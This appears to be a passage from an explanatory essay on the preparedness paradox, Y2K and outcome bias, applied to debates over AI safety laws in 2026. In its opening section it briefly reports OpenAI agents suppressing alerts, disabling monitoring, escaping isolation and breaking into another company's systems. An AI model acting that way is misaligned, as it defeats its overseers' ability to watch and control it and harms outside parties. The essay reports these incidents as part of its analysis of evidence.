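Something like this happened at OpenAI in the autumn. The company started a new disclosure policy and searched its old records, and the cases came out in batches. A chart by date of publication would show an alarming rise from September, although most of the first 19 cases happened in May or June. New reporting duties will probably have the same effect, starting with California's this year and New York's in January. A jump in reports in 2027 could therefore be a sign that the laws are working.

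The number of reported near misses can also fall without AI becoming safer. A company that looks less carefully finds less, and OpenAI's own agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Companies also have a reason to disclose less, since California's complaint quotes OpenAI's published reports against it. METR acknowledges that it was aware, while writing its report, that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so the lawsuit gives companies a reason to disclose more as well.

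The nuclear programme handles this better, though imperfectly. The law requires operators to report certain events, and analysts weigh each event by how close it came to disaster instead of just counting events. The number of reports and the total risk can follow different trends. The NRC reviewed 253 event reports in 2018 and only 165 in 2024, but it found no significant trend in the total risk from precursors over the decade to 2024. Inspectors also find problems that operators haven't reported, such as a failed emergency generator that was one of the ten precursors in 2024.

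METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. For now, each company decides what to look for and mostly what to publish, and OpenAI itself applied the "critical" label to its cases. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents when California sued, and the complaint cited more than 80, so investigators with a subpoena learned of roughly three times as many incidents as the public did. That gap is little evidence of whether AI became more dangerous in 2026.

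## Why does successful prevention come to look like a false alarm?

If an AI law prevented a catastrophe, people would see the law's burdens but not the catastrophe. Some would conclude that the law's supporters had exaggerated the danger. This is the *preparedness paradox*, in which effective prevention makes a danger look smaller than it was.

### Three ideas that people confuse

Many people call this the "prevention paradox", but that name belongs to an older idea, which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981 using heart disease as his example. A preventive measure can do a great deal for a population and very little for any one person in it. If seat belts save one life a year for every 10,000 people who wear them, they save 5,000 lives a year among 50 million wearers, yet each wearer has a 99.99 percent chance that the belt won't save their life that year. Drivers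 can therefore know exactly how risky the roads are and still feel that the belt is hardly worth the trouble.

A *self-defeating prophecy* is a warning that leads people to prevent what it predicts. In the Bible, Jonah tells the people of Nineveh that their city is about to fall, they mend their ways, and God spares them. The forecast turns out to be false because people believe it. The preparedness paradox concerns what people believe afterwards, and it would apply to Nineveh if the citizens had later decided that Jonah's warning was baseless. It can also arise without any warning. People who have always had clean tap water may come to think that water is naturally clean.

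"Prevention paradox" took on its second meaning during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the virologist Christian Drosten, who was advising the German government, told *The Guardian* that Germans could see that their hospitals were not overwhelmed and did not understand why the shops had to shut. He called this the prevention paradox, and a German congress on prevention circulated the interview in early May (Deutscher Präventionstag, *Germany’s leading coronavirus expert Christian Drosten on the ‘prevention paradox’*, 2020). Journal articles now use the phrase in Drosten's sense too, including *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026).

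The shift from one meaning to the other is understandable. Rose noted that doctors who practise prevention have few grateful patients, because their success consists of something not happening.

Contreras and colleagues explain why a well-controlled epidemic is so hard to see. If a disease puts many of its victims in hospital, hospitals will fill up even when only a small share of the population is infected. The authorities therefore have to keep infections so low that most people don't know anybody who is ill. Almost everyone knows someone with a cold, because nobody tries to stop colds. As a result, people have the least personal reason to think control is necessary where it works best.

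### From a warning to a weaker rule

The paradox matters because people's beliefs about a danger affect how much they spend on preventing it. Suppose engineers warn a river town that it will flood about once every ten years. The town raises taxes and builds a levee, which cuts the yearly chance of a flood to 1 percent. Several years pass without a flood. Residents pay for the levee's upkeep every year but can't see the floods it has prevented. Newcomers who have never seen the town flood build houses on the low ground. Fewer people think of the river as dangerous, and a candidate for mayor promises to spend the maintenance money on something else. The levee decays, and the risk of a flood rises again when there are more houses for it to damage.

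To illustrate the harm of mistaking successful prevention for a false alarm, suppose a town stops maintaining its levee after ten years without a flood, and the yearly flood risk immediately returns to 10 percent.

| What the town does | Chance of at least one flood in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Builds no levee | 96% |
| Builds a levee and maintains it | 26% |
| Builds a levee and abandons it after ten quiet years | 89% |

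If the town gives up the levee, it is almost as exposed as if it had never built one. A better levee also makes the town more likely to give it up, because long stretches without a flood become more common. If the levee had cut the yearly flood risk only to 5 percent, the town would have had a 60 percent chance of ten years in a row without a flood. At 1 percent, the chance is 90 percent.

The residents are right to infer from ten quiet years that the remaining risk is low. But they mistake it for the baseline risk, which is what they need to know to decide whether to keep paying.

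New Orleans shows parts of this pattern. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that the federal government expanded its work on the city's levees after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, three years before that date. President Clinton reorganised the federal disaster agency, FEMA, after Hurricane Andrew in 1992, but the preparations lapsed when no major storms followed.

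Public concern also faded after Katrina. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named repairs to the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern. The two polls asked different questions, which explains some of the drop, though probably not all of it.

None of this proves that the levees' success made people careless. Large public works are delayed for many reasons, and a series of mild hurricane seasons would have calmed people whether or not the levees worked. A disaster elsewhere can also reverse this complacency. Experts were calling the levees in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but large-scale action came only after Katrina. In 2006, 64 percent of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control,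 including many in Los Angeles who would get little direct benefit.

An AI safety rule could weaken with less public notice than a levee budget. SB 53 lets developers rewrite their own safety frameworks, so a company that came to see the danger as overblown could relax its precautions without a vote in the legislature. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but this is not a clear example because the company gave a different reason.

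### Do voters reward prevention?

Healy and Malhotra also measured what politicians gain from preventing disasters. For each of the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, they calculated how much federal disaster money each county had received in the previous three years. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then compared each county with itself over time, since a county that floods often may also have always leaned towards one party. They also allowed for storm damage, the county's previous vote and anything that affected the whole country in a given election.

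Voters rewarded relief spending: raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect, with an estimate slightly below zero. This study was large enough for that null result to be informative, unlike the small medical trials that Altman and Bland criticised. Even the top of the 95 percent range for preparedness is only about a seventh of the estimated effect of relief on the same scale.

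The neglected spending was a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage in the next four years and about $15 in total. The margin of error for the four-year figure runs from under $2 to about $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. They also caution that these are averages. If the government funds the most urgent projects first, each additional dollar will do less good.

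Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Before the 1988 election it was spending 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and before the 2004 election only 5 cents. FEMA officials told Healy and Malhotra that spending shifted partly because critics of the response to recent disasters had focused on failures to help the victims.

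It is less clear that the preparedness paradox explains how people voted. Healy and Malhotra list it as one possible reason, since nobody can observe the damage a disaster would have done without the preparations, but they did not test it directly. They did test some of the others. Voters might have been unsure which president deserved credit for a long project, but projects that began and ended within one term earned no votes either. Voters might have overlooked small projects, but large ones did no better.

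Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Collective relief, such as money for clearing debris, brought no detectable gain in votes even though its results are easy to see, so voters may simply like receiving money. Only 0.4 percent of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward prevention if they were paid directly.

Some kinds of prevention are popular. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on airport security, which passengers can see, and Healy and Malhotra suggest it may have spent too much. In the late 1990s, a FEMA programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants to prepare for disasters and worked openly with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in counties that received grants than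 elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain that. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme was credited with limiting.

### The charm against tigers

In an old joke, a man on a train keeps throwing powder out of the window to keep tigers away. When another passenger points out that there are no tigers there, the man takes their absence as proof that the powder works.

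The man in the joke makes an error as serious as the one in the river town. He would see no tigers if the powder kept them away, and he would also see none if there were no tigers in the area. A quiet journey is equally likely in both cases, just as an absence of catastrophes is equally likely whether the rules are effective or unnecessary. When nothing happens, people who conclude that the danger was exaggerated are assuming that the baseline risk was low, and people who conclude that the precautions worked are assuming that it was high.

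The preparedness paradox can therefore become an excuse for failed predictions. Somebody has nearly always taken some precaution, so a forecaster whose predicted disaster never happens can always claim that the warning prevented it. The forecaster can then claim to be right whether or not the disaster happens, and a theory that fits both outcomes equally well gains no support from either.

During the pandemic, *Lockdown-Mythen* (2021), an essay in the German newspaper *Welt*, complained that people were using the prevention paradox to explain away the gap between grandiose predictions and what had actually happened. People have argued along the same lines about the year-2000 computer problem for a quarter of a century.

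Contreras and colleagues come close to the tiger error when they call not knowing anyone who is ill "a strong indicator of successful pandemic control". On its own it isn't, because people would have the same experience if the disease were rare or mild. They avoid the error because they also report that the disease had a high hospitalisation rate, and that many people did know someone who was ill in places that acted late or too weakly.

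A levee's defenders can answer the tiger objection by checking how high the water rose against it during a storm. If the mark is above street level, the town has evidence that the levee prevented a flood. The man on the train has no such evidence that he kept tigers away. A defender of an AI rule who appeals to the preparedness paradox needs similar evidence, such as a record of an attack that a required safeguard stopped.

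### GPT-2 as a false alarm

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a text in a plausible style. The company published a small version but held back the full one, saying it feared people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages. By November, when it published the full model, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

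OpenAI described its decision to withhold the model as an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. But people now often retell the episode as a false alarm, in which OpenAI called a weak text generator too dangerous to release, then released it, and nothing happened. They are also judging the decision by its outcome, a habit that psychologists have studied in the laboratory.

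The sceptics have a better case here, though, than with most records without incidents, because the precaution ended. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of GPT-2, about the same size as the full model, in August 2019, and since that November anyone has been able to download the full model itself. The years since then are direct evidence about the risk without the precaution, and they suggest that the risk was low.

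Supporters of caution can also draw the wrong lesson from OpenAI's decision to delay releasing the full GPT-2 model. The absence of a wave of machine-written propaganda during the delay doesn't show that holding the model back worked, because no such wave followed its release either. At most, the nine-month delay could have allowed time to study the model and build tools for detecting its writing, and a count of misuse cases doesn't measure that benefit.

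GPT-2's harmlessness is also weak evidence about the models of 2026, which can break into other companies' computers. OpenAI's stated worries about GPT-2 were spam and deception, which are far from a catastrophe as California defines it. Someone who concludes from 2019 that AI companies exaggerate is generalising from one company's judgement of one model. How far that judgement is a guide to the present depends on whether the company is still making the same kind of mistake.

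### AI as the new Covid

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, describes AI as the latest in "a series of panics" that all proved wrong. Its examples include a 1964 prediction of an age of famine and claims in the early 1970s that the Earth, which now has eight billion people, could not sustain four billion. But you can't tell from a list of predictions that did not come true which were false alarms and which were warnings that people heeded. The famine prediction was some of each. Farmers in Asia and Latin America fed many of the extra people by adopting new high-yielding wheat and rice, but plant breeders had started developing these crops in the 1940s, so the warnings of the 1960s were not the only reason famine was avoided.

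The same list includes a pundit's 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths. CSIS counts this as another failure because Covid killed 7 million people in three years, but that figure includes only reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would normally have died. Those deaths also occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines, and the pundit may have been forecasting deaths without either. This warning is an especially odd one to call a panic, since the pandemic arrived within about a year.

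In *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (September 2026), the American writer Michael Lind argues that existing laws, with modifications, are adequate to deal with any threats from AI. He is sceptical of both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new law because he thinks both treat AI as a single technology, rather than a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and national security.

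That argument doesn't depend on the absence of catastrophes, and it could be right even if the danger is large. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack fits it well, since the state is relying on older laws. But the state sued after the break-in, and such lawsuits prevent disasters only if the fear of being sued makes companies careful beforehand.

The comparison in Lind's title persuades only readers who already regard Covid as a panic, and whether it was one is still in dispute. Five years after the pandemic began, Germany's virology society, GfV (2025), wrote that parts of the public now have a false or badly distorted picture of the scientific findings. It also acknowledged that some early assessments of the danger had been premature. The word "panic" blurs two separate judgements, since a person can think that the virus was dangerous and also that some restrictions did more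 harm than good.

People who argue about Covid restrictions can at least compare deaths in countries and regions that closed schools or banned gatherings at different times. No such comparison is possible for AI laws, because no place has yet had an AI catastrophe, with or without those laws.

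## Was Y2K a disaster averted or a false alarm?

The year-2000 computer problem (Y2K) allows comparisons between countries that AI does not. Every country faced the same fault on the same date, and some spent far more than others preparing for it. Almost nothing went badly wrong anywhere, and people still disagree about whether the preparations were the reason.

### The two-digit year

Computer memory was expensive in the 1960s, so programmers saved space by storing only the last two digits of each year. *New Initials, Old Issues* (Loeb, 2026) gives the example of calculating the age of somebody born in 1950. A computer would correctly get 49 in 1999 by subtracting 50 from 99, but in 2000 it would subtract 50 from 00 and get −50. The program might then carry on regardless, save the wrong number or stop working, and Loeb writes that it was next to impossible to predict which.

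American data standards published in 1968 and 1971 made six-digit dates normal. Robert Bemer warned about two-digit years in 1971 and wrote in 1979 that programs might fail in 2000. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that nearly all programmers knew of the problem, but most organisations put off repairs until the late 1990s.

The repair was simple but tedious. Programmers could rewrite dates with four digits or, where there was no room, tell the program to treat 00 to 50 as the 2000s and 51 to 99 as the 1900s. Chips built into equipment were harder to fix because the hardware had to be replaced, according to an article on The Conversation.

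### What people expected, and what they paid

The main fear was that many systems would fail in the same hour and bring others down with them. President Clinton said in 1998 that unrepaired computers might cause only "a rash of annoyances" but could also affect electric power. A minority expected society to collapse and stored water and canned food.

By late 1999 most officials in English-speaking countries expected only minor trouble at home and worried more about other countries. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2004) describes a British business group that advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. Paraguay's Y2K coordinator predicted that disruption would force the government to declare martial law.

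Nobody kept a reliable account of the cost of Y2K work. The Conversation puts it at about $300 billion worldwide, while Quiggin and Umpleby both cite figures of up to $500 billion. Umpleby attributes about $100 billion of that to the United States. Australia's official estimate was A$12 billion, but Quiggin suspects this is too high, because the federal government, which was more thorough than most, spent only about half a billion. A typical organisation spent less than 1 percent of its operating revenue, so managers could often approve the work without waiting for a new budget.

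### What failed

Some systems did fail. Two weeks into January 2000, Goodwin reported in *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* that safety systems at ten nuclear power stations had failed simultaneously, heart-monitoring machines had stopped working, and American intelligence satellites had been out of action for hours. Goodwin argued that any of these failures would have been big news in another week, and seemed trivial only because people had expected an apocalypse.

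Most of the failures were small. At a conference of Y2K managers in late January, Umpleby heard that 80 percent had been insignificant, 16 percent had caused brief interruptions and 4 percent had caused significant ones. Chips built into equipment, the source of the worst fears, failed least often of the seven kinds of system listed. The worst failure Quiggin found reported in Australia and New Zealand was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

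The count of Y2K failures depends on what the coordinators chose to record, as with reactor meltdowns. They set a threshold for "reportable" failures so that minor ones would not swamp them. Very few faults reached it because staff fixed so many quickly. Companies had also switched off a lot of equipment for the night. Some power equipment failed, but demand was low and other plants covered the gap.

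Experts told Goodwin that only about 5 percent of the problems would appear in the first days of January. The rest would emerge over the year, for instance on 29 February, because some programs might not treat 2000 as a leap year. These later problems never appeared in noticeable numbers, and within months governments closed programmes they had planned to run for years.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

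Quiggin was one of a small group of sceptics whom opponents called "Pollyannas". He published his doubts in the Australian press in 1998 and 1999, so his argument isn't just hindsight, though he also has a reason to defend his earlier prediction.

Quiggin's main evidence is that countries and firms that did little to prepare also did well. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15 percent of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern European countries almost entirely ignored the problem, and their most memorable failure seems to have been a Slovenian magazine that printed the wrong date. In Australia, 42 percent of small and medium-sized firms planned to do nothing. None of these groups suffered a wave of breakdowns. Defenders of the repairs replied that such countries depended less on computers, but Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy. He adds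 that countries relying on old mainframes and programs should have had the most trouble.

His other evidence comes from 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year and their accounting programs had to process the date "00" months early. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 percent of failures would happen in 1999, 10 percent on 1 January 2000 and 55 percent over the rest of that year. By that forecast, 2000 would bring roughly twice as many failures as 1999. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate was that there would be no critical failures in 2000 either.

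Although the best estimate is zero, seeing no critical failures in 1999 is also compatible, by the rule of three, with an underlying average of up to three, which would mean up to about six in 2000. That assumes failures are independent, but six would still be nowhere near the collapse of society. A more serious weakness of the 1999 evidence is that accounting programs look ahead to future dates, while power station controls mostly deal with the current date. The lack of failures that year was therefore better evidence about payrolls than about power grids. For the grids, Quiggin argues separately that equipment loses track of the date whenever somebody changes its battery, so a machine that depended on the right date would already have been failing for years.

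He concludes that the best policy for most systems was "fix on failure", meaning wait for something to break and then repair it. Organisations routinely handle computer faults this way, and engineers design dangerous machinery to fail safely, such as level crossing gates that drop shut when the power goes off. He makes an exception for the few systems an organisation can't do without.

A report by the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, which coordinated the American effort, gives Quiggin some support. The council reported that more than 70 percent of surveyed companies had experienced Y2K faults before January 2000, and that the public had noticed almost none of them. It concluded that most problems "could be fixed without people being inconvenienced". Quiggin took this to mean that small firms had successfully fixed faults as they occurred.

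Quiggin argues that so many organisations paid for full repairs because their managers faced lopsided incentives. A manager who recommended waiting would save some money if all went well and take the blame if it did not. Recommending a check of everything carried almost no risk, because managers could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The danger of lawsuits made the incentives more lopsided, especially in the United States, where juries had little sympathy for companies that ignored a known risk.

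This explains how organisations could have overspent, but it doesn't show that they did, because the same managers would also have paid for repairs if the danger had been enormous. The willingness of so many executives to spend money is therefore weak evidence of danger, although Umpleby reports people using it as evidence of danger.

### The case for the repairs

The people who did the repairs saw faults that outsiders could not. A 1998 audit of 100,000 personal computers in Britain found that a quarter could not handle the date change. A manager at the supermarket chain Sainsbury's told Goodwin that its tills and crucial parts of its supply chain "would have stopped dead" without repairs.

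Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years later in a blog post, *Y2K*, and several practitioners argued with him in the comments. One had written software for medical laboratories and found faults that would have affected companies testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Even a day's failure would have mattered, because samples spoil, some tests are urgent, and a backlog builds up. Another suspected that Australia's welfare system would have failed to pay large numbers of people, perhaps for days. These people have an interest in believing their work mattered, but they had also read the code. Quiggin agreed with them about critical systems, but said that his own office, which mostly wrote reports, had been advised to check its microwave ovens.

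Umpleby's most important evidence is that the countries that seemed to do little about Y2K had more work under way than was visible. When Italy's coordinator finally asked the main utilities about their repairs, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had been working with them for some time, and apparently nobody had told the government. Shell ran training seminars abroad and shared what it knew about vulnerable systems. Motorola paid for extra support that kept paging and radio networks in Italy running over New Year. Critics often pointed out that the Italian government had spent only £1.6 million, but according to Gartner this covered just the running costs of the coordinator's office. Gartner sold advice on Y2K, so it had a reason to defend the spending, though the error it described is easy to check.

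Late starters also had an easier job. When engineers realised in 1997 that chips in equipment might be a danger, they had to find all of them and work out which were faulty. Early starters published their results, so later ones could go straight to the faulty products. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power grids, water networks and gas pipelines, so a repair by one of them could serve customers in many countries.

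Russia and Ukraine provide the most specific example of a danger that somebody removed. In spring 1999 American and European organisations learned that the computers monitoring nuclear reactors there had the fault. Without repairs, operators would have had to shut down the reactors, and a reactor needs electricity to cool its core for many months after it stops. The coal, oil and gas plants also had faulty automatic controls and could not have both cooled the reactors and supplied the public. Engineers from several countries repaired the essential equipment, and staff ran some plants by hand. This is stronger evidence than the mere absence of a disaster, because Umpleby identifies the fault, the harm it could have caused and the repair that prevented it. But Goodwin reports that many Russian organisations set their clocks back to an earlier year, and the ease of that fix partly supports Quiggin's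 argument.

The two sides interpret the same decision in opposite ways. Western governments had planned to evacuate many embassy staff from countries they considered vulnerable, but dropped some of these plans in late 1999. Quiggin notes that those countries had done little extra work in the meantime, and infers that officials had quietly stopped believing in the danger. Umpleby explains that American embassies had asked multinational companies about the local utilities and learned that the repairs were in good shape. Umpleby's account fits the timing better because it identifies what officials learned that autumn.

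### When the comparison group gets the treatment too

Quiggin gives two arguments against the idea that a few countries did the hard work on Y2K and the rest were free riders who copied it. First, the official account had always been that safety depended on checking vast numbers of individual devices, and inspecting lifts in one country does not make lifts in another safe. Second, if copying did work, Australia should have done the same as Italy and saved most of the A$12 billion it spent.

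Umpleby's account weakens the objection about inspections. A late starter could skip the inspection and just learn which makes of lift had the fault. That works for standard products, but somebody had to read the programs that banks and ministries had written for themselves. An industrial country like Italy must have had many such programs. Either Italian organisations repaired them without telling their government, or the programs worked well enough without repairs.

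The point about Australia is harder to answer, but it concerns what one country should have done, not whether the fault was dangerous. A country can wait for others to publish their findings only if some of them do the work first. Australia would also have been gambling that the findings would arrive in time.

Statisticians call this problem *spillover*, when a measure applied to one group also affects the comparison group. In a town where most people are vaccinated, the unvaccinated also catch the disease less often, so comparing the two groups makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. Defenders of the Y2K repairs spoke of a similar "herd immunity". The invented numbers below show how misleading such a comparison can be.

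| Number of serious failures | No repairs anywhere | Country that repaired thoroughly | Country that did little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault, and repairs spread abroad | 1,000 | 10 | 20 |
| Minor fault, and repairs stayed at home | 20 | 10 | 20 |

In January 2000 people could see only the last two columns, which are identical in both rows. Anyone making a simple comparison would conclude that the repairs prevented ten failures, but in the first row they prevented 990.

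Before 2000, programmers could copy an unrepaired system, set its clock forward to 2000 and watch what happened. Few other dangers let anyone observe the counterfactual so directly, and the tests leave little doubt that many programs would have gone wrong. They could not show whether thousands of faults on the same morning would have added up to a disaster, or whether staff would have cleared them in a week. To learn that, researchers would have needed to measure the losses of organisations that used their own old programs, repaired nothing and received no help. Neither Australia's official report, at 17 pages, nor America's, at about 30, weighed the costs against the benefits.

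The year 2038 will bring another chance to test whether repairs prevent computer failures. Many computers count time as the number of seconds since 1 January 1970, and that year the number will outgrow the space that older systems allow for it. Governments could record beforehand which systems get repaired.

### A real fault and a bill that was too high

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. Nearly everybody, including Quiggin, agrees that there was a fault that would have done damage. Whether the spending was in proportion to it is still in dispute, and the existence of such a fault does not settle that.

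Suppose a company has 100 systems with the fault, and repairing each in advance costs $20,000. Ten are critical, and a failure in any of them would cost $1 million. The other 90 would cost $5,000 each to fix after they failed. Doing nothing would cost $10.45 million and repairing everything costs $2 million, so the programmers can truthfully say that they saved the company more than $8 million. But repairing only the ten critical systems and fixing the rest after they failed would have cost $650,000, so a sceptic can also truthfully say that about two-thirds of the repair budget was wasted.

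The answer then depends on whether the company could have identified the ten in advance. If, as Loeb held, nobody could predict how a given program would react, the company had reason to check them all. One of Quiggin's commenters said from experience that a team could check a hundred modules, find nothing, and then find a fault in the next one that might be trivial or far-reaching. Quiggin's view fits better where it was clear without reading any code that little was at stake. Another commenter remembered completing a Y2K compliance report for a calculator program that never used the date.

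Most likely, the repairs to power, banking, hospital and payment systems were worth their cost and much of the other Y2K work was excessive. Nobody knows how much was excessive, because governments closed their programmes without working it out.

The public was less cautious. In a 2000 survey of 1,750 computing professionals and consumers, 63 percent said Y2K had been mostly hype. Quiggin looked at 160 news stories from October 2003 that mentioned Y2K, and most of them used it as an example of an unfounded scare or referred to the boom in equipment sales it caused. The preparedness paradox would produce this opinion even if the repairs had prevented a disaster, so the opinion is no evidence that they didn't.

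### Y2K in the AI debate of 2026

According to The Conversation, climate change deniers and opponents of vaccination often cite Y2K as proof that experts can't be trusted. From August to November 2026, several writers used Y2K to argue against warnings about AI.

Willies (2026) made the comparison from the left in late August, in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*. He accepts that the date fault was real but argues that commercial interests inflated the fear around it. Similarly, he argues that executives exaggerate AI's power to justify huge investments and the replacement of workers. He still wants the government to regulate deceptive claims, protect workers and demand transparency.

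In September, Veiga (2026) reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Four days later, in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up Into One Package*, Strom (2026) wrote on the conservative site HotAir that there was a lot of circumstantial evidence that the panic had been planned in advance, though he conceded there was "no direct proof". In November, Smith (2026) wrote in the subtitle of *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective* that the nation should modernise, "but safely".

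People who take the AI danger seriously have used Y2K in much the same way. The title of Noonan's 2023 column, *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, implies that Y2K was not real.

Like Lind's comparison with Covid, these arguments persuade only readers who already share the writer's verdict. The evidence on Y2K isn't clear enough to strongly support either side. Loeb, who thinks the challenge was "successfully met", says Y2K can't show whether AI will end the world. He draws a more modest lesson, that societies can come to depend on a technology without noticing, as banks, telecoms and oil companies may now be doing with AI.

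### What carries over to AI

Quiggin's point about credit applies almost unchanged to AI. If no catastrophe happens, AI companies and regulators can credit their own work, as Y2K officials did. Amodei could also credit the safeguards, since he warned only of what might happen without them.

Spillover is likely to be a bigger problem for AI than it was for Y2K. A company usually sells the same model everywhere, so a precaution it takes to comply with a California law also protects people in states with no such law. If no catastrophe happens in either place, we will learn very little about the law by comparing them.

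However, managers at AI companies face different pressure from managers in 1999, when almost nobody lost by preparing too much. An AI company that delays a model to make it safer can lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause for a similar reason. Quiggin's explanation for the waste on Y2K therefore gives less reason to expect AI companies to overspend on safety, although it could still apply to regulators, who don't bear the cost of the rules they write.

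The blog post *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026) lists Y2K's deadline and known repair among the differences. Once the deadline passed, the worst Y2K forecasts were plainly wrong. Some AI warnings now have dates too, but a 2027 without a catastrophe would not settle the argument, because companies will have released newer models by then. Y2K repairs also lasted for decades, while a safeguard that works on one AI model may not work on its successor. Programmers could test for Y2K failures by setting a computer's clock forward, but no equivalent test can show what later AI models will do.

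"Fix on failure" makes sense only for the smaller harms from AI. It was a sensible policy for payroll errors because they were common, limited and reversible. It also suits a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong refund, but not an attack that kills fifty people. Quiggin himself made an exception for critical systems, and California's law covers only risks on the scale of such an attack. To use his argument against the law, a sceptic has to show that such an event is too unlikely to prepare for, and the smooth start to the year 2000 doesn't show that.

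His reasoning from the early failures of 1999 can also be applied to AI. In both cases there were many small faults and no disaster. But in 1999 companies found and repaired their faults with hardly anyone noticing, which was good reason to expect they could cope with more in 2000. By contrast, in July 2026 OpenAI did not know for days that its agents had broken into another company.

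## Why do people judge safety decisions by how things turned out?

Quiggin thought managers overspent on Y2K partly because they would be blamed if they waited and something failed, even if waiting had been sensible. Judging a decision by its outcome instead of what the decision-maker knew at the time is called *outcome bias*. Lewis and Simmons (2020), in *Prospective Outcome Bias*, write that people condemn wise decisions that end badly and praise unwise ones that end well.

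Outcome bias is easy to confuse with *hindsight bias*, which is misremembering how predictable an outcome was. Suppose a doctor recommends an operation that kills 8 percent of patients, and the patient dies. People who now feel that the death was always likely are showing hindsight bias. They are showing outcome bias if they accept that the chance was only 8 percent but still think worse of the recommendation than they would have if the patient had lived.

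The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in his 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He told people how a series of events had ended and asked them to guess how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. Their guesses were higher than the estimates of people who didn't know the ending. People who had been told it were largely unaware of this effect, so they overestimated what they would have known without being told.

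California's claim that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" is open to the same distortion, because the state made it four months after the attack. The best check on such a claim is what people knew beforehand. A team at OpenAI had seen agents get around their isolation in late May, which supports the state's claim.

### A heart operation and a roulette wheel

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tried to measure outcome bias separately from hindsight bias. They told participants the exact probabilities that the decision-maker had faced, so nobody could reasonably infer from a bad result that the risk had been higher than it looked. They varied only the result, keeping the decision, the reasons for it and the odds the same.

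In the first of five experiments, 20 students read 15 short medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies.

The students rated the quality of the thinking behind each decision, from 3 for clearly correct to −3 for inexcusable. When the man lived, the doctor's decision averaged 0.85, close to the point labelled "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too". When he died, it averaged −0.05, which means the students judged operating and not operating to be about equally good.

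Across the matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points. Students rated the successful version higher in 44 percent of pairs, the failed version higher in 9 percent, and both the same in the rest. Most pairs therefore did not show the bias, but every student saw both versions, and many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it.

Real doctors usually know more than a paragraph can convey, so the students may have doubted that the paragraph gave them all the facts. Baron and Hershey therefore tried simple gambles. A man can take $200 or bet on a fair roulette wheel, with an 80 percent chance of winning $300. Even if he turns down the gamble, he learns how it would have ended. Forty students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30.

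| What the man chose | How the gamble ended | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| The gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| The sure $200 | He would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The sure $200 | He would have won nothing | 15.1 |

The man who takes the sure $200 ends up with the same money whether the gamble would have won or lost, but the students still judged his caution more favorably when the gamble would have lost.

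Another possibility is that people use "bad decision" loosely, to mean a decision with a bad result. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 29 students to predict a doctor's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. They told the students that hospital staff, not the doctor who made the decision, carried out the operation, so its result should not have affected the predictions. Even after Baron and Hershey left out students who thought that results ought to matter, the predictions were slightly higher after a success, by 3.4 points.

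The last experiment tested whether people give more weight to results than to good judgement. Participants imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. One deck was ordinary, with equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck and won, then switched to the ordinary deck and won again. In another, the classmate made the same choices and lost both times.

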